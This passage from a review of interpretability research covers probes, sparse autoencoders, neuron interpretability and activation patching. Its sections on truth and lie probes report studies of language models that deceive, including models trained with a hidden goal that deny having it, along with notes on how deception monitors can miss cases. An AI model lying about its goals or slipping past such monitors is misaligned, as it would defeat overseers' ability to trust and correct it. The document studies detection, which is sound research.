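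Elazar and colleagues also concluded that grammatical relations matter, but their evidence for this is weaker, because the procedure deleted 738 directions and deleting 738 random ones was almost as destructive. The result for phrase starts also doesn't show that BERT never uses them, since the test covers only the final step and earlier layers may already have used the information. When BERT had to guess hidden words, deleting phrase starts lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, compared with 0.3 for random directions, so BERT may use them slightly even at the final step. The method also removes only information that a linear probe can find.

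### The network that learned Othello

The best-known case in which researchers both read a representation and showed that the network used it involves the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. A move is legal only if it traps some of the opponent's discs in a line, which changes their colour. The state of the board therefore depends in a complicated way on the whole sequence of moves.

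In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Its input was a list of squares, such as "E3", and its only task was to predict the next legal move. It had no description of the rules or the board. Its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memorised games can't explain this, because a network trained without any games that open with C5, a quarter of all possible games, still made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time when tested on games with every opening.

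Probes then predicted whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on more than 20% of squares, only slightly better than on a network with random weights. Nonlinear probes reduced the error to 1.7%, compared with about 26% on the random network.

To find out whether the network used this information, Li and colleagues picked a square and adjusted the activations in small steps until the nonlinear probe reported a different state for it. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting each illegal move predicted and each legal move missed as one error. The unedited network averaged 2.68 errors against the altered board, and the edits reduced this to 0.12. On 1,000 boards that no legal game could produce, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. This second result is especially convincing because the network can't have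 learned what to do from games that contained those boards.

The paper concluded that the representation was "nonlinear in an essential way". A year later, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the same network and found a linear one. They labeled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), rather than by whether it was black or white. Linear probes reached 99.6% accuracy for mine, yours and empty, compared with about 75% for black, white and empty.

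The first labels, "black" and "white", failed because a disc's reading depends on whose turn it is. If +1 along some direction means "mine" and −1 means "yours", a black disc reads +1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's, and a white disc does the opposite, so no cut-off can separate black from white. A nonlinear probe can get round this by also decoding whose turn it is. At least part of the nonlinearity therefore came from translating "mine" and "yours" into "black" and "white".

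The new description also simplified the edits. Adding a single vector to the activations changed a disc from "yours" to "mine" and left an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the edit. Adding the "empty" vector erased a disc and left an average of 0.02 errors.

The network uses its record of the board, but probably not for everything. From about the middle of the game, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct set of legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. Perhaps the network has a shortcut for nearly full boards, where most empty squares are legal moves. It still used its record of the board late in the game, since edits to late positions worked, with 0.112 errors on average. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, have since trained seven language models on the game and found that they too learn the layout of the board.

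If nobody had thought to try "mine" and "yours", which nothing in the data suggested, the evidence would have kept supporting a wrong conclusion about how the network represents the board. So a poor score shows only that one kind of probe didn't find one particular concept. A good score is limited too. The nonlinear probes did find black and white, even though the network's code was simpler in terms of "mine" and "yours". Edits worked with both descriptions, so they didn't by themselves show which was better.

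### Probes for truth

Researchers can calculate the correct state of an Othello board, but nobody has the equivalent for a truth probe, which would be a list of what the model represents as true. Researchers instead use sentences whose truth seems obvious and hope that the model represents them the same way.

Herrmann and Levinstein's example of truth probes that failed on negated sentences comes from their earlier experiments in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023). There, they also tried to repair the probes by adding the original, un-negated facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data. Accuracy on the negated facts rose from around 40%, which is worse than guessing, to only 53–60%, depending on the layer.

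A score below 50% suggests that the probe has learned a consistent pattern, but the wrong one. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) shows how this can happen, using classifiers trained only on the words of statements, not on the model's activations. One of them learned which cities go with which countries from sentences like "The city of Paris is in France", and scored 35% on the negated versions, where the same pairs have opposite labels. But on most of the truth datasets in the paper, the word-only classifiers did little better than chance, so wording alone can't explain every successful truth probe.

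Levinstein and Herrmann also tested a method that needs no labels. It gives the probe pairs consisting of a sentence and its negation, and trains it to assign them probabilities *p⁺* and *p⁻* that make this quantity small:

*(1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²*

The first term rewards giving a sentence and its negation probabilities that add up to 1, as they should, and the second rewards confidence. But a probe that gives 0.97 to every sentence without a "not" and 0.03 to every sentence with one scores almost perfectly on both terms, regardless of which sentences are true. On two of the three layers tested, the probes did roughly this and were only 55% and 57% accurate.

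Even an accurate probe might not reveal a belief. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine an investor whose uncle gives stock tips that are reliably wrong. The investor can make excellent forecasts by reversing the tips. These forecasts depend entirely on the uncle, but he doesn't believe them.

Later work found that a probe's success on negated statements can depend on the layer it reads. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes at every layer of four small models. In the main model, which has 32 layers, probes trained on statements about cities got the negated versions almost exactly backwards in layers 4 to 10 but handled them well in the middle layers. The choice of layer can't fully explain the 2023 failure, which occurred in the late layers of a different model. Probes also had trouble with longer lists. One trained on statements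 that count two cities ("Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille") had an AUROC of only 0.57 on lists of five, although a probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82. Putting "Is the following correct?" before a simple factual statement produced a truth direction almost at a right angle to the original one.

Researchers disagree about whether a model has one truth direction or many. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes transferred between sets of factual questions but generally not to more specialised tasks, and argued against a universal direction. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, think that models have both general and specific directions. In a model with 70 billion weights, probes transferred well among definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics, but almost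 entirely failed (AUROC of about 0.55) when the model changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed to be an expert. A probe trained on all these cases together did well on each of them, so the earlier failures did not show that the model lacked a general direction.

### Probes for lies

A lie detector has to identify statements that contradict what the model itself takes to be true, but a probe can score well without doing this. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe on one model's activations detected falsification in transcripts that a different model had written, with an AUROC of 0.979. The probed model was processing these transcripts and had told no lies itself. Despite the high AUROC, the probe missed many cases when false alarms were kept rare. It caught 57% of cases at a false-alarm rate of 2% on neutral turns, and only 19% at a rate of 1%.

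How well a detector works also depends on the type of deception. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), a detector that was almost perfect on instructed deception barely worked on spontaneous deception. Berger (2026) points out in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* that models can also mislead people without saying anything false, which a probe for false statements isn't designed to catch.

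The best result so far comes from *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026), which trained probes on about 163,000 transcripts covering many kinds of falsehood. Half of the transcripts contained a falsehood, usually a statement that contradicted something earlier in the same transcript. The hardest test used two models, only one of which had been trained to have a particular hidden goal. Both denied having the goal, which was a lie only for the model trained to have it. A probe distinguished the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995, catching 94% of the lies with a false alarm rate of 3%.

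Because the visible text was the same, the probe can't have relied on wording. This result is much stronger evidence than a high score on ordinary lies, but it still depends on a working definition of belief. Hollinsworth and colleagues count a model as believing something if the context clearly supports it, if the model says it when nothing pushes it to say otherwise, or if its training required it to absorb the claim. The test also measures only detection, so it doesn't show whether the model uses the same information when it lies.

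Ying and colleagues tested whether a model uses the information about truth that can be read from it, but they did not run this test for lies. They pushed the model's activations along its truth directions and observed how its answers changed. Pushing along a direction specific to one type of truth made the model more confident in correct answers relative to incorrect ones, but pushing along the general direction, which predicts truth across all the types, made its performance slightly worse.

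## Do sparse autoencoders find features of the network or of the tool?

A probe can only find a property that someone has thought to look for, so the first Othello researchers, who tested for "black" and "white", missed "mine" and "yours". A sparse autoencoder learns its directions from a large collection of unlabelled activations, without a list of properties. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) used one in *Towards Monosemanticity* to extract many interpretable features from a one-layer language model. Their company, Anthropic, later trained one with about 34 million latents on a commercial model, and its researchers thought this was still orders of magnitude short of a complete set of features. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* points out that nobody has defined precisely what a complete set would be.

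The dictionary depends on the network, but it also depends on how researchers trained the autoencoder, and the two influences are hard to separate.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, write the method as two steps. An encoder turns the activation *h* into a long list of latent values *z*, and a decoder turns *z* back into an approximation *ĥ* of the original:

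*z = σ(W₁h + b₁)*

*ĥ = W₂z + b₂*

Each column of *W₂* is one direction in the dictionary, usually scaled to length 1. The function *σ* sets most of the latents to zero. Training adjusts *W₁*, *W₂*, *b₁* and *b₂* to make this quantity small, on average, over many activations:

*‖h − ĥ‖² + α × (sparsity penalty)*

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, and *α* sets the weight of the penalty. In the oldest design, *σ* is ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, and the penalty is the sum of the latent values. A TopK autoencoder keeps only the *k* largest values, so it doesn't need a penalty. A JumpReLU autoencoder learns a separate threshold for each latent and sets values below it to zero.

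The text French A has activation (2, −1, 0.5). Suppose the dictionary includes the French direction (0.6, 0, 0.8), along with (0.8, 0, −0.6) and (0, −1, 0), and the encoder gives these latents the values 1.6, 1.3 and 1.0. With *k* = 2, the autoencoder keeps 1.6 and 1.3 and drops the third. The decoder then computes 1.6 × (0.6, 0, 0.8) + 1.3 × (0.8, 0, −0.6) = (2, 0, 0.5). This matches the original activation on the first and last neurons but has 0 instead of −1 on the middle one, so the squared error is 1.

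### Why the solution need not be unique

The training formula rewards a dictionary for describing activations accurately with few latents. It doesn't measure what the later layers do with those activations, so the network may use a different description.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), describes a case called absorption. Suppose a network has one direction for French and another, at a right angle to it, for recipes, and every recipe in the data is in French. One possible dictionary has a latent for each direction. On a French recipe both latents have the value 1, so the sparsity penalty is 2. Another dictionary has a latent for "French, but not a recipe" and a latent for the sum of the two directions. It reconstructs every text equally well but needs only one latent for a French recipe. If the summed direction is scaled to length 1,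 this latent's value is √2, so the penalty falls to about 1.41. Training therefore favours the second dictionary, even though its "French" latent is 0 on French recipes, where the network's French direction is active.

Chanin and colleagues, whose analysis the survey follows, found an example in Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google. One latent seemed to represent words beginning with S but did not activate on "short", where a latent specific to that word was active instead. Switching off the "short" latent greatly weakened the model's preference for the correct first letter, while switching off any other latent had little effect. This is good evidence of absorption for one latent in one dictionary, and it shows how someone monitoring the "begins with S" latent would miss an ordinary case.

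A larger dictionary can also split one feature into several, such as "French" into "French news" and "French recipes". The network may or may not treat the two differently, since a larger dictionary can score better in training even when there are no finer distinctions to find. Makelov and colleagues generated artificial activations from exactly two sources in 100 dimensions. Over a wide range of penalty strengths, a randomly constructed dictionary with 1,000 latents had a lower total of error and penalty than the best dictionary with two.

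Training also adds some arbitrariness. An autoencoder's weights start out random, and training improves them in small steps until no small change helps. There are many such stopping points (local optima), and the starting weights affect which one training reaches.

### Changing only the seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured how much the features an autoencoder learns depend on its random starting weights. They trained two autoencoders with about 32,000 latents each on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. Both saw the same activations in the same order, and only the starting weights differed.

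The latents have no natural order, so latent 17 in one dictionary may correspond to latent 20,345 in the other. Paulo and Belrose therefore paired them one to one to maximize the average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. They did this once with the encoder's directions and once with the decoder's, and counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times and a similarity of at least 0.7. Random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are nearly at right angles, so chance would almost never produce a match.

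Only 42% of the latents were shared. The share was 30% in Llama 3 8B, a larger model, with a dictionary of 131,000 latents. Comparing more runs increased the number of matched latents only slowly. With nine autoencoders trained on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical one still had no match in any of the other eight.

Many of the unmatched latents looked meaningful. One was labeled "abbreviated country name in United States Supreme Court case citations", and the label predicted fairly well which passages activated it. Its partner in the other dictionary had a similarity of 0.10 and a label about characters embedded in longer words. A researcher who had trained only the first autoencoder might have reported a feature for Supreme Court citations, and one who had trained only the second would probably not have found it. In Woodward's formula, *M* was the same in both cases, so the difference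 must have come from *u*. The network still had the information when the second autoencoder was trained on it, and the second dictionary may have described the same citations with a different set of latents.

### Changing the width or the text

Leask and colleagues (2025) asked whether latents are the basic units of a network. Basic units should be complete, so that a larger dictionary has nothing to add, and atomic, so that they don't break down into smaller parts. According to Shi and colleagues, the latents failed both tests. Adding latents from a larger dictionary to a smaller one reduced its reconstruction error by about 10% when the added latents were unlike any it already had. Leask and colleagues also trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 directions in a GPT-2 dictionary, treating each direction as an activation. With only 2,304 latents, it explained 55% of the variation among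 the directions, using about four latents for each.

The first result shows that the smaller dictionary left something out. The second is harder to interpret. Training an autoencoder to be sparse favors merging things that often occur together, since using one latent for "French recipe" is sparser than using two, so it isn't surprising that many latents can be broken down. But the experiment examined only the dictionary, not GPT-2's behavior, so it doesn't show whether the smaller parts are any closer to the units the network uses.

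In the same study, 94% of latents recurred between two seeds, in dictionaries of only 3,072 latents. Paulo and Belrose found that overlap falls as dictionaries grow, which may explain why the figure for Llama was only 30%. They also found more overlap with the older ReLU design than with TopK. The claim that latents recur across seeds therefore means little without the dictionary's width and design.

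The choice of text can also lead an autoencoder to find features that the model doesn't use. The essay *Are the features learned by the model the same* describes a hypothetical language model that never saw Wikipedia in training. An autoencoder trained on the model's activations for Wikipedia pages may find a latent for Wikipedia's citation style because it helps compress those activations, even though nothing in training would have led the model to dedicate a direction to that style. In a more worrying example, an autoencoder trained on transcripts of strategy games might find a latent for strategic deception when the model relies on a broader feature for power dynamics that looks distinctive in those games. A monitor built on that latent would then miss deception in other settings.

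Both examples are hypothetical, but there is some experimental evidence that the text matters. Gerasimov and colleagues cite work by Cho and colleagues in which latents recurred more often across seeds when the training text came from the model itself than when it came from outside sources. The essay also proposes a test in which someone tries, without using the dataset, to tell five real latents from five made-up directions with similar properties. If the latents belong to the network, its weights should act on them differently than on arbitrary directions.

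### What recurs when single latents do not

Some researchers think the instability depends partly on settings. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) want every paper to report consistency between runs, alongside reconstruction error and sparsity. They measure consistency by pairing the latents of two dictionaries and averaging the pairs' similarity. With suitable design choices, TopK autoencoders on language models scored about 0.80.

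The score is an average similarity, so 0.80 doesn't mean that 80% of the latents recurred. If three pairs have similarities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.55, the average is 0.80, but only two of the three pass a threshold of 0.7. The measure is still useful. When Song and colleagues tested it in an artificial case where they knew the true features, it reliably indicated how well the autoencoder had recovered them. On real models, it also correlated with how similar the labels were.

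Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, varying only the starting weights, and calculated how often each individual latent reappeared. They called a latent stable if it recurred in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it recurred in at most 5%. They also compared several autoencoder designs, all with 16,384 latents. In the table, explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures.

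| Design | Latents active at once | Explained variance | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| ReLU | 91 | 85.6% | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

The ReLU design is by far the most stable, but it reconstructs less well for a given number of active latents. Allowing a TopK autoencoder fewer active latents makes it more stable but less accurate. Longer training helps, but the unstable share levelled off at about 8%, even after 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Gerasimov and colleagues got around the trade-off by pooling the latents from several runs, keeping the ones that recurred most and training briefly from there. The resulting dictionary was more stable and explained nearly as much variance.

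Removing the unstable latents damaged the reconstruction much less than removing stable ones, even when the team removed four times as many to compensate for their being active less often. The unstable latents also tended to respond to the surface of the text. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their labels, compared with 11% for stable latents.

The unstable latents covered much the same region of activation space from run to run. A subspace is the set of points that can be reached by combining a group of directions, such as a plane within a room. The main subspace of one run's unstable latents accounted for another run's unstable latents almost as well as for its own. To see how this could happen, the team built artificial activations in 32 dimensions from 100 known features. Eighty had their own directions, and twenty lay in a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the eighty in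 nearly every run, but latents for the other twenty recurred only about a quarter of the time. The twenty features were real, and the autoencoders found their plane but divided it differently each time.

So a latent that doesn't recur may still reflect real structure, but the evidence supports a claim about the subspace, not about that latent. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that this explains every unstable latent in a real network.

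Agreement between runs can also be misleading. Shi and colleagues report that one family of autoencoders seemed unusually stable, but every run had started from the same point. The advantage disappeared when the starting points varied. Paulo and Belrose learned that a widely used collection of autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models had all been trained with the same seed, which probably inflated the agreement that another team had found between layers. Varying the seed also doesn't remove a bias in the training objective. If the objective favours a "French" latent that doesn't activate on recipes, training may produce that latent in every run.

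### How a latent gets its label

So far the latents are only numbered directions, and a dictionary with thousands or millions of them is too large for people to label by hand. Researchers usually collect passages in which a latent is active and ask a language model to describe what the passages have in common. A model then uses the description to predict the latent's activity on other passages, and researchers score the description by how good the predictions are.

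The passages that activate a latent most strongly are a poor sample of everything it responds to. The twenty highest-scoring texts for a latent might all be French recipes because the collection contains many of them, even though the latent activates more weakly on French of every kind. Those texts would make the latent look narrower than it is. When absorption occurs, the top examples can make a latent look broader than it is. The top examples for the Gemma latent all begin with S, and they don't show that it does not activate on "short".

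People also find meaning in such lists very easily. Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) included a control that shows this in their BERT experiment, in which a direction's apparent meaning changed with the dataset. According to Shi and colleagues, people found a pattern in 80% of the lists of top sentences for neurons, 82% of those for randomly chosen directions, and only 14% of lists of random sentences. The patterns were therefore mostly real similarities between the sentences, but they were just as common for random directions, which nobody had reason to think the network used. Nearby activations tend to come from similar texts, so the extreme end of almost any direction will contain texts with something in common.

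*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* makes the related criticism that automatic labels describe what activates a latent, and that researchers write them without checking how the latent affects the model's output. The paper also warns that a label can hide how a latent's activity depends on context, and that nothing prevents a dictionary from containing several latents with nearly the same meaning. Its replication of Anthropic's procedure on Llama 3.1, an open model, extracted features, but thematically similar ones were hard to tell apart.

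A description of a neuron based on the texts that activate it can be very different from one based on its effect on the model's output. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that one neuron in a Llama model pushes the model towards the word "John" both in a question about the author of the fourth Gospel and in one about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. The texts that activate this neuron mix religion with computer security, but its effect in both cases is to promote "John". The automatic description, based on activating texts, did not mention John.

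### Three ways to test a label

Suppose that a latent responds only to French recipes and someone has labelled it "French text".

In a detection test, a judge (usually a language model) reads the label and decides which of a set of passages activate the latent. Paulo and Belrose used 100 active and 100 inactive passages per latent, and the average score was 0.72. The test's difficulty depends on the inactive passages. Suppose a latent is labeled "French text" but activates on only a narrow kind of French text. If the inactive passages are random web pages and only two are in French, the judge makes two mistakes in 200 and scores 99%. If they are all French novels, the judge answers "active" every time and scores 50%. Detection tests are good at catching wrong labels, but they catch an overly broad label only if enough of the inactive passages fit it.

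Simulation is a stricter test. The judge uses the label to predict how active the latent will be at each word, and the test compares these predictions with the real values. With the label "French text", the judge would predict activity throughout a French recipe, including the cook's remarks about the weather, while the latent might respond only to the ingredients. This catches labels that identify the right passages for the wrong reason. But the test uses existing texts, so if two properties always occur together in them, it can't show which one the latent responds to.

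The third method is to write new texts that fit the label. If the label is right, a French love letter should activate the latent, but it won't. Of the three methods, this is the best at exposing a label that describes the collection of texts rather than the latent. However, it checks only what the label mentions. If a latent responds to both French and chess notation, every French text will activate it and nobody will think to try chess. Detection or simulation might reveal the response to chess if the passages cover the latent's whole range of activity and not just the top.

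None of these tests shows that the network uses the latent. A good score also doesn't show that the network has learned anything, because Gerasimov and colleagues found that latents from a network with random weights can score highly on detection too.

### Are neurons readable after all?

Researchers took up sparse autoencoders largely because they had given up on interpreting individual neurons. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that giving up on neurons had been a mistake. Cammarata works at the interpretability company Goodfire and helped find some of the evidence that had led researchers to do so.

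Modern language models are transformers, in which every layer reads from and adds to a shared list of numbers called the residual stream. Part of each layer is a small network called an MLP, and the argument is about the neurons in its hidden layer.

Earlier measurements had been discouraging. Bricken and colleagues scored the neurons in their one-layer model for interpretability, and the median score was 0 out of 14. In the same year, OpenAI researchers could explain about 1.7% of neurons by their most generous measure. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a much larger open model, Cammarata treated each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. About 90% of these halves had one main function, 7% had two related functions, and 2–4% remained unexplained.

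The essay acknowledges that the percentages depend on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that began by detecting the letters "iy", grew to detect "diy" and then responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls this recursive generalisation and counts it as orderly growth, but another person might call it two jobs. It also matters what the same auditors would find in randomly chosen directions, because Bolukbasi's readers found patterns in 82% of them.

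The companion paper relies less on this kind of judgement. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs (the experts). When they silenced the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations at each step, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents describe neurons, and tested the descriptions in all three ways. The descriptions distinguished passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Replacing a neuron's activations with ones simulated from its description repaired 73% of the repairable damage caused by removing the neuron. A model could also use the descriptions to write texts that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

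The 95% figure is the least impressive of these results because random text contains few near misses. The simulation result is stronger because it measures the effect on the model's predictions as well as the match with the activations. But it applies to strong activations, and Tigges and colleagues agree that some neurons do have several unrelated functions.

At Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap reached a similar view in November by looking at what neurons contribute to the output. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. Changing a model's answer about a fact usually required changing many neurons, but most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), they tried using neurons for safety work. Neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search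 but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons worked about as well as trained methods for steering a model's behaviour.

### Objections to the new view

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied Goodfire's 2.9% limit to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, but a larger number. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% between the smallest model and the largest, while the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. This is compatible with every neuron having a clear meaning. But nobody could read an explanation of one token that listed 286,000 neurons, however good the labels were.

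The same study suggests that the router may partly explain why the neurons look specialised. If it sends mostly cookery texts to one expert, that expert's neurons will look specialised in cookery partly because they rarely receive anything else. In two mixture-of-experts models, sorting the tokens with a standard clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective as the router did. The study didn't run this test on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token it is, so the effect may be smaller there.

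*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) focuses on which texts are used to test the descriptions. People want interpretability mainly for situations that nobody anticipated, so this critic would like to see tests on nonsense, on patterns that a model must learn from the prompt, and on prompts designed to break its safety training. A neuron that is easy to describe on ordinary text may behave quite differently on these.

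One can also accept much of what Goodfire found and still believe in superposition. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects networks to squeeze extra features into the residual stream, where space is short, but not into the MLP neurons, because doing it everywhere would create too much interference. If so, readable neurons would be little evidence about autoencoders trained on the residual stream. The earlier post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that neurons can respond to unrelated things without superposition. For example, features can lie at right angles to each other but not line up with the neurons. The French direction is one such feature. It mixes the first and third neurons, and would do so even if the network had room to spare.

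### How the old evidence came apart

The best-known neuron that responds to unrelated things is in InceptionV1, an image network, and responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Almost none of the neurons in the network's last layer were interpretable, and researchers took this as a sign that the network had too few neurons to give each concept its own and was using the same neurons for unrelated concepts.

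Cammarata retrained the network with the same number of neurons and the same images, but with later improvements to the architecture that help deep layers learn. In the new version, 99–100% of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly readable. Smaller versions had one neuron for cars in general where a larger network had several for particular kinds of car, but they didn't combine cars with cats. This counts against the idea that a shortage of neurons made the original so confusing, because a shortage should have made the smallest networks the most jumbled. It is weaker evidence about what the original neurons were doing, since a retrained network is a different network. Cammarata also retrained the original design, which still produced messy late layers, and found that even its least readable neurons had spread into neighbouring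 concepts rather than arbitrary ones.

Another piece of evidence was a circuit that Cammarata and Chris Olah found in 2019. A car feature seemed to spread into a set of neurons that detect dogs. They concluded that the network was storing the car in a combination of those neurons for later layers to recover, and the circuit became the standard illustration of superposition. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination, that it was the only example the two of them ever showed, and that nobody seems to have published a second.

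The connections in that circuit are the same as they were in 2019, but Cammarata has withdrawn the inference from them, which assumed that later layers used the stored car. Harding's use condition requires such use, and a picture of the connections into the dog neurons could not show whether the network met it. The new reading of the neurons has to meet the same condition, and activating texts alone can't show that it does.

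## What does changing a network's internal state prove?

To find out whether a network uses the information that a probe or a latent picks out, researchers have to change the network's internal state and see how the output changes, as they did when they edited Othello-GPT's board. Such experiments are stronger evidence than correlations, but it is easy to conclude too much from them.

### Three ways to intervene

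Ablation removes a component's contribution. The simplest version replaces the component's activations with zeros, but zero isn't always neutral. Changing French A's reading along the French direction from 1.6 to 0 doesn't remove the information about language, because 0 is a typical English reading. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider it slightly more principled to substitute the average over a dataset. The average for the four example texts is 0.875, about halfway between the two languages.

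Steering adds a multiple of a chosen direction to the activation, so that *h* becomes *h + αv*. Adding twice the French direction to English A gives (2.2, 0, 0.6) and raises its reading from −0.2 to 1.8. If the network then starts replying in French, Joshi and colleagues call the direction a control handle. It might still mix French with something else, such as formality, and other directions might work just as well. Before saying that the network represents French this way, Joshi and colleagues would want evidence that steering also works on new kinds of text and doesn't change unrelated behaviour.

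Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the network into another. It is more controlled than ablation because the experimenter chooses how the two runs differ.

### A patching example

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes the procedure as three runs. In the clean run, the experimenter gives the model a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and saves the activations. The corrupted run uses "The Colosseum is in". The patched run uses the corrupted prompt with one component's activation replaced by the saved one.

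A language model gives every possible next word a score, called a logit, before it turns the scores into probabilities. Suppose the scores are as follows:

| Run | "Paris" | "Rome" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 14 | 10 | 4 |
| Corrupted | 9 | 13 | −4 |
| Patched | 12.5 | 10.5 | 2 |

The fraction restored is the patched difference minus the corrupted one, divided by the clean difference minus the corrupted one:

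*(2 − (−4)) / (4 − (−4)) = 6/8 = 0.75*

This component's activation restores three quarters of the preference for Paris. The result concerns only the landmark, because nothing else differs between the prompts. A component that recognises English would do the same thing in both runs, so this experiment can't find it. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest looking for that component by patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt.

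The difference can also rise merely because a patch damaged the network. If the damage left both words with a score of 9, the difference would be 0 and the fraction restored would be 0.5, even though the score for "Paris" had not changed. Checking the two scores separately would reveal this.

### Necessary and sufficient

Copying clean activations into a corrupted run (denoising) tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying corrupted activations into a clean run (noising) tests whether it is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two tests can give different answers. Suppose the behaviour requires two components, A and B. Denoising A alone does not restore the behaviour, because B is still corrupted, but noising A breaks it. If instead either component is enough, noising A has no effect, because B still works, but denoising A restores the behaviour.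 A researcher who ran only denoising in the first case, or only noising in the second, could wrongly conclude that A plays no part.

A component near the output can also pass a sufficiency test easily. In another of their examples, a network completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" in two steps. An attention head, a component that moves information between word positions, copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace". A neuron in the next layer then combines the two words and raises the score for "Prize". Patching only the neuron's clean activation into a run on random words restores "Prize", because that activation already includes the effect of the head's copying. Noising shows that the head and both words are necessary too.

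### How the choice of method affects the result

Zhang and Nanda tested whether patching results depend on how researchers corrupt the prompt. One method swaps the landmark named in the prompt for another, and a second adds random noise to the vectors that stand for the landmark's words. An influential earlier study used noise and concluded that GPT-2 XL processes facts mainly in its early-middle MLP layers. Zhang and Nanda found the same clear peak in the effect of patching when they used noise, around layer 16, but it hardly stood out when they swapped landmarks. The peaks were two to five times higher with noise.

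Zhang and Nanda also studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences like "Mary and John went shopping, and John handed the milk to". To answer "Mary", the model has to detect that John appears twice. Earlier researchers had found attention heads that copy the right name to the end, called name movers, and other heads that steer the name movers away from the repeated name's position. On ordinary sentences, the name movers give 58% of their attention to the right name. Swapping names preserves this pattern with the roles reversed, but adding noise splits the name movers' attention, with 26% on one name and 21% on the other. Restoring the heads that guide them recovered all of the model's preference for the right name after a swap, but only about half of it after noise. Noise therefore seems to disrupt the mechanism as well as remove the information. They call this evidence tentative and do not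 claim that the results obtained with noise are illusory.

The choice of metric can also change the result. Measuring probability missed one of the two heads in GPT-2 Small that work against the right answer. After a swap, the original right name had an average probability of only 3%, so no patch could lower it by more than 3 percentage points. Patching this head lowered it by 2.2 points, just short of the threshold for detection. The logit difference has no such floor, and measuring it did detect the head. The choice of which name to corrupt also changed the result. Corrupting John's second appearance missed most of the three name movers, while corrupting the two names at the start of the sentence nearly always found all three.

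In Woodward's formula, the corruption and the metric are part of *u*, and reporting a single combination hides that source of error.

### When the rest of the network compensates

Removing a component may barely change the output because the rest of the network compensates. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that ablating one attention layer caused another to compensate. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so would have been an obvious reason for backups to develop.

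Rushing and Nanda (*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, 2024) measured how much a network compensates when an attention head is ablated. If a head's own output adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct next word, but ablating the head lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. They ablated one head at a time in several models and found that the models partly compensated for many heads in the later layers. The amount of self-repair for a given head varied greatly from word to word, and sometimes exceeded what the head had contributed, so that removing it improved the prediction.

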